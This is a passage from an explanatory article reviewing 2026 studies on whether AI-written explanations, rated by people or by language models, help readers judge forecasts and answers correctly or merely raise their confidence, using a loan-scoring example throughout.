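People cast the votes, but language models produced most of the attribute scores. If a model scored responses as correct because they sounded right, its correctness scores would partly measure plausibility. Some of the results also look like noise, such as the finding in two of the MT-Bench lists that responses that agreed better with the given information were less likely to win.

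*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data closer to the loan example, because each rationale came with a probability and the outcome was later known. The data come from a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which people forecast world events and explained their forecasts. Other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 of these rationales from 1 to 5, without seeing the probabilities.

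The average rating had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, but 0.62 with the length of the rationale (measured as the square root of its word count). Length was almost unrelated to accuracy. A single outcome is a noisy test of a probability, so no rating could have correlated strongly with the accuracy of single forecasts. When the researchers compared forecasters instead, the correlation between ratings and accuracy rose to 0.40.

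They also had GPT-4o score 60 reasoning patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. A combined score reached correlations of 0.23 for forecasts and 0.50 for forecasters. The researchers had fitted this score to accuracy, an advantage the human raters didn't have. Even so, it was better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying the best ones.

### Which energy forecasts got the best explanations?

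In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested what raises the ratings of explanations for forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They varied four factors:

- The forecasting program was XGBoost, a random forest, a neural network or SARIMAX. SARIMAX is a classical statistical model whose coefficients people can inspect directly.
- The information about the forecast included SHAP values, values from a similar method called LIME, or neither.
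- GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanation.
- The prompt followed one of eight strategies, from a plain instruction to merging several drafts.

Excluding some unsuitable combinations left 660 explanations, all about the same three weeks. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people, scored them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

The effect size in the table, omega squared, estimates how much of the variation in scores a factor accounts for. The ranges cover the criteria on which the factor had a significant effect.

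| Factor | Omega squared | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writing the explanation | 0.20 to 0.50 | DeepSeek-R1 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29, Llama 3.90 |
| Prompt | 0.04 to 0.14 | 4.01 to 4.44 |
| Forecasting program, without SARIMAX | 0.02 to 0.12 | XGBoost 4.38, random forest 4.23, neural network 4.19 |
| SHAP, LIME or neither | 0.02 | 4.28, 4.28 and 4.24 |

DeepSeek-R1 was both the best-rated writer and one of the judges, so self-preference may have widened its lead.

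The last row is the most worrying. Without SHAP or LIME, the writer knew the forecast and the inputs but had no measure of which inputs had driven the forecast, yet the average score hardly changed. Even the accuracy score, which was supposed to measure agreement with the SHAP or LIME values, was 4.49 without those values, compared with 4.53 for SHAP and 4.57 for LIME.

SARIMAX's explanations had the lowest average rating, 4.10. Under the same conditions, without SHAP or LIME, XGBoost averaged 4.39, the random forest 4.17 and the neural network 4.16. Lukassen and colleagues call this an "interpretability paradox", because SARIMAX is easier to interpret and, they say, forecast more accurately. SARIMAX was more accurate than the random forest and the neural network, but less accurate than XGBoost. R², the share of the variation in electricity use that the forecasts captured, was 0.69 for XGBoost,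 0.55 for SARIMAX, 0.37 for the random forest and 0.21 for the neural network.

SARIMAX's explanations scored about one standard deviation below XGBoost's on the criteria where the programs clearly differed, but at most 0.44 below those of the two weaker programs. They trailed the neural network's almost entirely on helpfulness. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that SARIMAX's explanations may have scored lower because language models have seen more text about feature importance than about statistical coefficients. A lender who chose a scoring program by its explanation ratings could reject one whose workings staff can inspect for themselves.

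### A placebo explanation

The follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness* by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), tested whether such explanations are useful to readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for non-expert readers and made all 2,730 judgments. The same two models had written the explanations from XGBoost forecasts and SHAP values covering 60 weeks.

One of the five experiments included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week, to test whether any text at all would raise confidence. For the loan applicant, the equivalent would be a rationale written for another applicant.

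| Task | Accuracy without and with explanation | Confidence without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the size of the forecast's error | 41.7%, 39.2% | 3.81, 3.92 |
| Same task, with a placebo added to the comparison | 45.0%, 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) | 3.81, 3.95 (placebo 3.90) |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3%, 57.9% | 3.97, 4.00 |
| Judge the error after seeing five examples, with or without explanations | 36.4%, 40.5% | 3.57, 3.57 |
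| Recognise forecasts based on corrupted inputs as unreliable | 30.0%, 15.0% | 3.82, 3.89 |

None of the accuracy differences in the first four experiments was statistically significant. That doesn't rule out a modest benefit, since accuracy was slightly higher with the real explanations in three of them. The first two experiments appear to have used the same task, data and explanations, yet accuracy with explanations was 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other. That difference is larger than any effect the explanations had in any of the four.

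The models also received the SHAP values in every comparison, so the explanations mostly repeated information they already had. A loan officer who can't read a SHAP table might gain more from the written explanations.

Lukassen and colleagues offer evidence that is suggestive at best for their conclusion that the mere presence of text raised confidence, whatever it said. The real explanations raised confidence by 0.14 points (p = 0.002) and the placebos by 0.09, which just missed significance (p = 0.051). The difference between the two wasn't significant either (p = 0.12). In the first experiment, adding an explanation to the SHAP values and accuracy statistics did not clearly raise confidence.

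The clearest result came from the fifth experiment, in which the researchers changed the data on past electricity use so that it looked too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, then reran the forecasts, SHAP values and explanations. The explanations described what the program had done with the false inputs, and the models caught only 15% of bad forecasts, down from 30%.

The same thing could happen if someone typed 180 instead of 1,800 for the loan applicant's monthly debts. A rationale saying that debts take only 4.5% of income would be faithful to the model and supported by the file, and it would make the low estimate look reasonable.

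### More confidence, but no more correct answers

People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate, as happened with the volunteers who tried to predict GPT-4's answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same in the first of three experiments for *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 students visual puzzles with a missing panel. The students answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the important parts of the image.

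Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the system's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Average confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups attempted similar puzzles. The system was right on six of every ten. Students without help got 24.6% right, and the four groups with help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding written explanations, heatmaps or the system's probabilities for each option to the answer made no significant difference.

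Students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the system's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The explanations may have made the errors harder to notice, but the overall test of differences between the groups was not significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, so the errors may not have been equally easy to spot.

### Explanations that readers can check

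The third experiment had a much better result. Eighty students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Students saw | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
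| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students followed more of the correct answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was higher than the system's 60%, so they weren't just accepting more answers. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which may be a copying mistake, but the difference in accuracy is large.

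Students also rated the written explanations higher on the LSAT questions than on the puzzles. The average ratings were 4.40 versus 3.50 out of 5 for clarity and 4.45 versus 3.95 for trust, with a smaller difference for understanding, 4.40 versus 4.10. Students therefore felt they understood the puzzle explanations well, although those explanations did not improve their accuracy.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let people verify the answer, which is a plausible reason why results differ between tasks. A student can compare each step of a logical argument with the text of the question, but matching a verbal description to a pattern of shapes is harder. The two tasks also used different AI models and explanations, so the experiments can't isolate the cause.

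Evidence from other tasks also favours explanations that people can check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large 2025 experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. The evidence was one click away, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. All groups had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much the evidence helped. Fewer people opened all of it when they had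 a written explanation (55% to 57%) than when they did not (83%), which suggests that a fluent summary can partly replace checking.

An explanation that argues both sides may still help people who can't verify an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. The table's acceptance rates for wrong answers are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

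| Participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their data full reasoning helped equally well, and even one-sided arguments helped more than the answer alone. People did accept wrong answers least often when given the two-sided explanations. With only 25 people per group, each difference has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

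Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for a reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the reader judged it correctly without the explanation. The score is the reader's accuracy with the explanation, averaged across the four groups. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however often the model is right.

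In a small test, 19 students judged mathematical answers correctly 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In larger tests with language models as readers, more accurate models tended to have lower scores. Adding information from other attempts at the problem or from outside fact-checking helped, but changing the style of an explanation did not.

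The lender could show the line "1,800 of 4,000 a month" from the applicant's file beside the claim that debts take 45% of income. An officer could then check that claim in seconds, but couldn't check the predicted 18% chance of default the same way, because no line in the file contains the right probability. The default rate among similar past applicants would be more useful for checking the prediction.
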